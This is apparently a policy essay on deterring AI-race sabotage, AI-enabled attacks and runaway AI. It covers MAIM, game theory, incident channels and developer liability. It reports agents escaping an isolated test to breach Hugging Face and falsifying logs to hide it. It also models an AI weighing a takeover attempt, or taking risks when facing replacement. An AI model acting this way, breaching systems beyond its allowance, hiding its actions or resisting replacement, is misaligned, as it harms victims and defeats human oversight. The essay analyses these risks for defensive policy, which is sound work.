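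For now this reply is fairly convincing, since the largest training runs need big, conspicuous sites, and drones have already disabled smaller ones in the Gulf and Russia. It will weaken if developers learn to train one model across many places. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His objection applies mainly to missiles, since a cyberattack on software that all the sites share might disable many of them at once.

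*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make secret sabotage impossible. A state that wanted to carry out its threat might then have to fire missiles at its rival's data centre and risk nuclear war.

### Whether sabotage leads to war

American policy specialists are discussing the same options in case China gets ahead. In August 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) examined the choices policymakers would face as AGI emerges, from when neither country has it to when both do. In the passages TechRadar quotes from his report on the subject, Jacob Stokes lists sabotage and cyberattack first, suggests that these might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* nevertheless makes the report sound like a call for air strikes.

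The risk of retaliation is the main reason to doubt that China would go far in sabotaging American AI projects. Nuclear powers have avoided major direct wars with one another, and the same data centres may serve the economy and the armed forces, so an attack could seem more hostile than the attacker intended. Washington might also ignore the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. But Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a war there more likely. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might be more willing than China to attack, because it has less hope of catching up.

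Hendrycks and Khoja consider MAIM less dangerous than an unregulated race. If states explain in advance how they would move from spying to sabotage to strikes, each side has time to stop. Building data centres far from cities would also put fewer people near a strike. This answers part of the objection, because a warning followed by a minor cyberattack is safer than an unannounced missile strike.

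The reply is harder to defend when the sabotage is covert, because a secret attack that looks like a software bug cannot warn the victim that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That may be true when the aim is to delay a project, but a warning needs a sender the victim can identify. They also describe the threat as self-defence against a bid for total power, but a government that thinks it is only helping its companies compete will see an attack on them as aggression, and may respond accordingly.

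### The conflict with resilience

MAIM's supporters want data centres that might produce superintelligence to remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting such sites to defending against nuclear missiles, which the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972, partly because a side that felt safe might be more willing to strike first. They argue that states should likewise agree not to fortify giant AI sites, because even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. If a state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that its intentions were belligerent.

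An ally that has watched Iranian drones destroy customers' data has an innocent reason to build the same bunker, but a rival may be unable to tell from outside why it was built. Delaney's policy advice therefore depends on whether one prefers MAIM or an American race. Those who prefer MAIM should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can see in. Otherwise, Delaney recommends hardening data centres and learning to train models across several sites.

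The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it does for resilience | What it does to the threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out the computers that run models | Keeps hospitals and ministries working | Weakens it somewhat |
| Saving copies of a half-trained model | Shortens the delay after an attack | Weakens it somewhat |
| Burying a large training site | Protects chips from drones and missiles | Weakens it a lot |
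| Very strong cyber security | Keeps out thieves and saboteurs | Rules out the least violent attacks |
| Building far from cities | Reduces casualties | Makes an attack easier to justify |

Deliberately leaving an AI project's security weak is unwise, because a gap that lets Chinese intelligence check on the project may also let criminals steal the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want model weights strongly protected to keep terrorists from getting them. Inspections would give rivals the information they need without making the project easier for others to break into.

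An allied government will also alarm rivals less if it first protects the computers that run its vital services rather than a large training site. The distinction is imperfect, because computers that run services could also run thousands of automated AI researchers. A government that builds a large protected site should therefore state the site's purpose and let outsiders verify it where possible. If it hosts an American company's training site, it should consider whether a rival might regard that site as part of a bid for dominance.

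### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine how the United States and China might behave. In its simplest game, each country decides once, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff first.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
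| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and nothing from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Root likewise finds that mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

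In this game the sabotage happens, whereas MAIM is meant to deter by threatening it. Modeling MAIM requires a game in which the United States moves first and China sees that move, then attacks only if the United States has made a bid for dominance. The United States will hold back if it expects to do worse under attack than under restraint. But it also has to believe that restraint will keep it safe from attack, and China has to see US actions clearly enough to tell restraint from a bid for dominance.

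Root then changes the assumptions. In one version, AGI brings "wonder weapons" that could upset the military balance. In others, the countries play the game repeatedly or can strike first. All these changes strengthen the incentive to compete and make the situation less stable.

The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, a country that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last if the country values each round at least about 33 per cent as much as the one before. If a wonder weapon raises the reward for successful sabotage from 4 to 10, that figure rises to 78 per cent. A decisive weapon might also end the game, leaving the loser unable to retaliate.

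Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage adds 2 to both countries' expected losses, perhaps because frightened developers cut corners on safety. A lone saboteur's payoff falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the other country sabotages, doing the same yields −3 and cooperating yields −2, so cooperation is now better whatever the other country does.

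This depends on how the risk grows. If one saboteur creates the full risk of 2 and a second adds nothing, each country should cooperate if it expects the other to, and sabotage if it doesn't expect that, so the outcome depends on trust. If sabotage slowed a dangerous project and made everyone safer, as MAIM's supporters hope, sabotage would become more attractive again. Leaders' beliefs matter too. A discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that both sides may prefer racing to pausing if they think that catastrophe is very unlikely and that they would gain more by winning than they would lose by losing.

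### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The government would make the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The aim is to discourage aggression and keep leaders' options open.

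An ally could adopt much of this strategy without China's agreement, and most of the spending would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But the strategy could fail if AI produced a decisive weapon faster than anyone could counter it. Resilient data centres would not stop a rival from losing control of its own AI, and China might see the fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.

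### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and at different speeds in different fields. A discovery in biology, for instance, still needs testing and manufacture before it adds to a country's power. He therefore worries less about a sudden loss of the balance of power than about a growing series of attacks and accidents. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, asks the United States to do four things:

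- promise not to attack China's AI projects, and seek the same promise from China
- learn as much as possible about AI progress and dangers in China and elsewhere
- keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind
- make society and its AI systems resilient, including by dispersing, hardening and hiding parts of them

He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on the fact that neither side could win by striking first, and he wants AI systems to be robust enough to produce the same result.

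Two of Mazarr's aims conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's projects while concealing parts of its own, but if China did the same, each would know less about the other. Trying to stay level may also look like racing. Mazarr accepts that promises alone won't work because there is too little trust, and that leaders might be tempted to attack if a single profound threshold appeared. His plan is better suited to slow progress than to an intelligence recursion.

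### Promising not to use the advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became powerful enough to do so. One method is for a president to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, because breaking a public promise would damage the president's credibility at home and abroad.

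A more demanding method is to make the act itself very difficult or impossible. Delaney suggests that a model's basic instructions should forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build an AI without this rule. The United States may not want to accept such a strict limit. Some of the other mechanisms that Patell and Guest discuss depend on technology that does not exist yet.

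They identify two problems with promises of this kind. First, a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful. A $100 billion penalty would hardly restrain a government that expected AI to add trillions to its economy. American voters may also see no reason to punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Second, leaders can be replaced, or their intentions can change as they gain power, so China might trust one president's intentions and still fear the next one's.

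Restraint becomes easier if China is already uncertain about the danger. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can make one country dominant, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The combined danger is 10 per cent. If American promises and safeguards halved the 40 per cent figure, the combined danger would fall to 5 per cent. If China would risk war only above 8 per cent, that reduction would be enough to restrain it, but only until an election in Washington made it revise its estimate.

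## Dealing with groups and AI agents that threats do not reach

Threats and promises can influence a government such as China's, because it has something to lose and can change course. They have much less effect on some terrorists and criminals, and perhaps none on an AI agent outside its developer's control. Governments can still make attacks harder for such groups, contain a runaway agent, and penalise the company that set it running.

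### Why the threats fail

Threats against terrorist groups most often fail because the penalty would not take away anything they value. A bomber who expects to die does not fear prison, and the group's leaders may even welcome retaliation. They may still care about failure, since they lose trained members in a botched attack and gain little.

Criminals usually value their money and freedom but may have good reason to doubt that anyone can take them away. In May 2024 the United States charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running the ransomware group LockBit, and joined Britain and Australia in imposing sanctions on him. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so he can avoid arrest by staying there.

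An AI agent may meet none of the conditions for deterrence. It may never receive the threat, or it may process the threat without changing what it does. It may also finish its task and stop running before anyone can impose a penalty. The developer can retrain the model afterwards, but retraining fixes the fault whether or not the prospect of it ever affected the agent's behavior.

### Making attacks harder for groups

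Denial works even on people who do not fear punishment, because it lowers their chance of success and makes each attempt more expensive.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order and customer for signs that somebody is trying to build a dangerous virus or toxin. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a buyer refused by one company can try another. If each supplier catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries five has a 41 per cent chance that at least one will fill the order. If the first supplier to refuse warns the others at once, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

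The screening software also has to be updated as AI design tools improve. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that some screening tools missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After updates, the tools caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

Cloud companies can check who is renting large amounts of compute and who is paying for it. These checks are most useful against a group that wants to train a model, which takes many chips for weeks. Running a finished model may take only a few chips, and a request for that many looks like one from any start-up. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI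 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule based on nationality does little to stop a terrorist cell, which can use a front company in a friendly country, so the checks need to establish who really owns the customer.

Ransomware gangs depend on getting paid. In 2021 the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom that the American company Colonial Pipeline had paid. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police disrupted the LockBit gang in early 2024, but more victims were also refusing to pay, so it is hard to say how much the police contributed. Disrupting payments does less against terrorists, who collect no ransom and may need only a few thousand pounds.

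Finally, developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests and offer the riskiest functions only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call such safeguards "notoriously brittle" and say they have found no satisfactory answer to small groups gaining access to powerful AI. They also consider civil defence, such as a network for supplying countermeasures quickly after a biological attack, but note that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never occur.

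### A trial with laboratory novices

The value of these limits on AI depends on how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

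Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Allowing for the margin of error, AI could have lowered the completion rate by roughly nine percentage points or raised it by roughly six, so the trial could have missed a near-doubling of the rate. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences.

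The trial is good evidence that AI did not make laboratory work easy for beginners in 2025, but weak evidence about the risk now. The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that AI models became far better at simulated hacking during 2026, but we cannot infer from this whether they became better at coaching a beginner in a laboratory. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step.

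### What open-weight models change

Limits on access work best while a developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people download an open-weight model, the developer cannot close their accounts, watch for suspicious requests or update the safeguards in their copies. Users can also retrain their copies not to refuse requests. Generous and colleagues add that open models are close behind the leading commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

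If open-weight models are nine months behind, restricting a dangerous function gives defenders about nine months to repair vulnerable software, improve screening and stock medicines. Screening DNA orders continues to help after that, because the supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used to write it. Governments should therefore put more effort than they do now into checks on physical materials, alongside their work on model safeguards.

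### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during what was meant to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, by METR's count. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other models, applications or software packages.

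Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It said so publicly the next day. Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack, even though OpenAI had the agents' records. The agents had tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

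Hugging Face said the agents were trying to get the answers to a security test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, they had no political aim, and Hugging Face could not have stopped them by threatening to retaliate.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in a case involving Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. VOA mentions the breach only briefly and does not say what data the agent reached or how long the breach took to trace. If patient records leak, the harm to patients is the same whether a spy or a badly supervised agent took them.

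The consequences for OpenAI have so far been mostly legal and political:

- In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding answers (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).
- The same month, a lawsuit asked a court to stop its agents from hacking again, arguing that the company is responsible for their conduct. OpenAI calls the suit without merit, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.
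- On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company as a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that at least 80 other cyber incidents involved OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). According to SGGP's account of the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents. The company replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. The pause probably cost it more in the short run than any of the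 legal action, but OpenAI chose how long it lasted.

### Making developers and operators pay

A company can respond to a penalty even if its agent cannot. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | When it takes effect | What it does well | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Often years after the harm | Compensates victims | Small operators may be unable to pay |
| Fines | Months or years afterwards | Can punish a breach that harmed nobody | May be trivial for a large company |
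| Audits | Before the harm | Find weak safeguards in time to fix them | Auditors see only what they have access to |
| Suspension | Within hours or days | Stops the danger | Customers lose the service too |

Liability gives a company a financial reason to protect other people. Suppose better isolation for a developer's tests costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 20 to 5 per cent. If a breach costs the developer $100 million, the isolation saves it an average of $15 million a year, too little to justify the expense. If the developer must also compensate outsiders, bringing the total to $500 million, the isolation saves an average of $75 million a year and is worth buying.

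The size of a fine can depend on what the court counts as a violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation and orders requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments. If each of the 700 agents counted as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, or about 23 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in August. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users, and if a million misled users each counted as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. A fine linked to revenue is easier to predict. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $1.2 billion.

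Of these measures, only audits can prevent the first accident. An auditor could try to break out of a test environment before the developer puts a new model in it. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor or at least see the full findings, because a company that pays for its own audit can look for a more lenient firm the next year.

Suspending a model works fastest, but if hospitals use that model, they lose it just as they would if the provider withdrew it. That is the loss they were trying to guard against. After a breach during testing, the regulator could stop the tests and leave the public service running. It could not do this with an open-weight model, and would have to act against whoever runs the copies.

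Whoever controls an AI agent should be responsible for the harm it does. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. But if a shipping company gives another developer's agent the password to every server and it deletes a customer's records, the shipping company should pay much of the cost, unless the developer hid a known fault. Small operators should carry insurance, since a firm worth £1 million cannot pay a court order for £50 million.

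Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that reports within a day and shares its records, and increase it for one that conceals a breach. Victims should still receive full compensation.

### Can anything deter an uncontrolled AI?

Penalties on the developer may come too late if a much more capable AI escapes. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against such a system, because they think a self-preserving AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make people and governments respond to threats. If it could also copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect.

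Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more hopeful. He argues that an AI considering whether to seize control would find planning harder if people could contain it and society could live through the containment. That might deter it from trying. He divides containment into three classes:

| Class | What responders shut down | Damage from the response |
|---|---|---|
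| 0 | At most one data centre | Local |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Failing supply chains if it lasts for days |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Generous and colleagues mostly doubt that threatening punishment would work, while Gruetzemacher relies mainly on denial. An AI need not fear punishment to abandon a plan that it expects to fail. The papers disagree mainly over whether containment could still constrain a powerful AI. Gruetzemacher thinks it could if engineers relied on physical limits, such as a manual power station switch that no software can override. Neither view has been tested on such a system.

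The Hugging Face breach offers a little evidence about much weaker agents. They falsified logs, which suggests that the chance of detection affected their behavior, but they hid the attack rather than stopping it. Stronger monitoring might therefore lead agents to hide their attacks better instead of refraining from them.

Deterrence also depends on what the AI would get by holding back. Suppose that seizing control is worth 100 to an AI, continuing its normal work is worth 20, and being contained after a failed attempt is worth nothing. With a 30 per cent chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of 30, so the AI tries. If resilience cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected value falls to 10, and the AI does better to carry on working.

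But if the AI expects its developer to replace it next month, it may gain nothing by holding back, in which case even a 1 per cent chance is worth taking. Gruetzemacher notes that systems that expect to be replaced may take significant risks. Schelling's point about assurances applies here too. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but nobody knows whether an AI would value that, or whether it would weigh its options in this way.

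### The damage from shutting things down

An AI that can assess threats will also notice when a government is unlikely to carry them out. Suppose shutting down a country's networks for three days would cost £30 billion. Officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a suspected rogue AI will do £100 billion of damage if the networks stay on. The expected damage is £20 billion, so they don't order the shutdown. If shops could take cash and hospitals could work offline, the shutdown might cost only £10 billion, and the officials would order it. Gruetzemacher's argument is convincing here because resilience makes the government more willing to act whether or not the AI understands the threat.

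The argument for cutting power is much weaker. In a long blackout, hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and responders lose the phones and computers they need to find the AI. A country can reduce this harm by storing food, fuel and medicine, but it could hardly make weeks without electricity tolerable. Gruetzemacher would cut power on this scale only if people were about to lose control altogether, and only with extremely high confidence that the danger was real. He accepts that such confidence may not come quickly, and his framework does not cover how to detect and verify an incident. A hostile state might also fake signs of a rogue AI to get a government to black out its own cities.

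Restoring service is also risky, because any copies of the AI that survive on other computers may start running again once the network is back. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat before they lift the containment, which could turn a three-day shutdown into a much longer one. Many of the computers holding copies may be in other countries, and he acknowledges that his framework does not cover the international cooperation needed to remove them.

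Deterring an AI also conflicts with secrecy, because the AI has to know that people can contain it. Generous and colleagues warn that AI models already train on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A government could announce that it has tested its containment plans but keep the methods off any computer that an AI might read.

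No government should rely on deterring an AI, but many of the preparations are worthwhile anyway. The best ones to start with are automatic cut-offs for accidents, which involve no intention that a threat could change. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher wants similar cut-offs for AI to disconnect the system if the cut-off itself breaks. Disconnecting the system is safe for a research agent, but for an AI that runs a water supply, it is safe only if there is another working way to run the supply.

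### Keeping an accident from looking like an attack

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and shut down a Chinese port. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to computers in the United States and suspect the American government. A direct channel could let Washington explain the accident before Beijing retaliates.

An explanation alone may not be enough, because an attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident. Suppose China thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the incident was deliberate, and that Washington would call it an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. The explanation lowers China's estimate to 33 per cent. If Washington also stops the agents and hands over records that match what the port's engineers saw, which it might do in only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to about 8 per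 cent.

The United States and China have been discussing an emergency channel since 2023. People who attended a 2024 meeting of officials in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But in November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They returned to the idea of a channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both of them.

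In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese text uses "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say who would run the channel, the news site Arab48 reported. The White House also did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

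Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested how the two governments might notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. An agent that broke into websites or other systems in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

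Reporting by companies matters because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard of. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, and China might have retaliated by then. The victim should therefore be able to ask through the channel, "Is this yours?", and the other government should be able to get an answer from its AI companies within hours. Both sides would have to protect the information they exchange, since records that prove an incident was accidental may also reveal a weakness in a port or a model.

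On 10 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these accounts reports that either government has used the incident channel, though a private exchange about a minor accident might never become public.

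The two governments could test the channel before they need it. Each could send the other a report of an invented incident at an unannounced time, measure how long the report takes to reach somebody who can stop the agents, and check whether the records are clear enough for the other side's engineers to use. The United States and its allies should do the same, since the agent that breached the Australian portal came from an ally's company.
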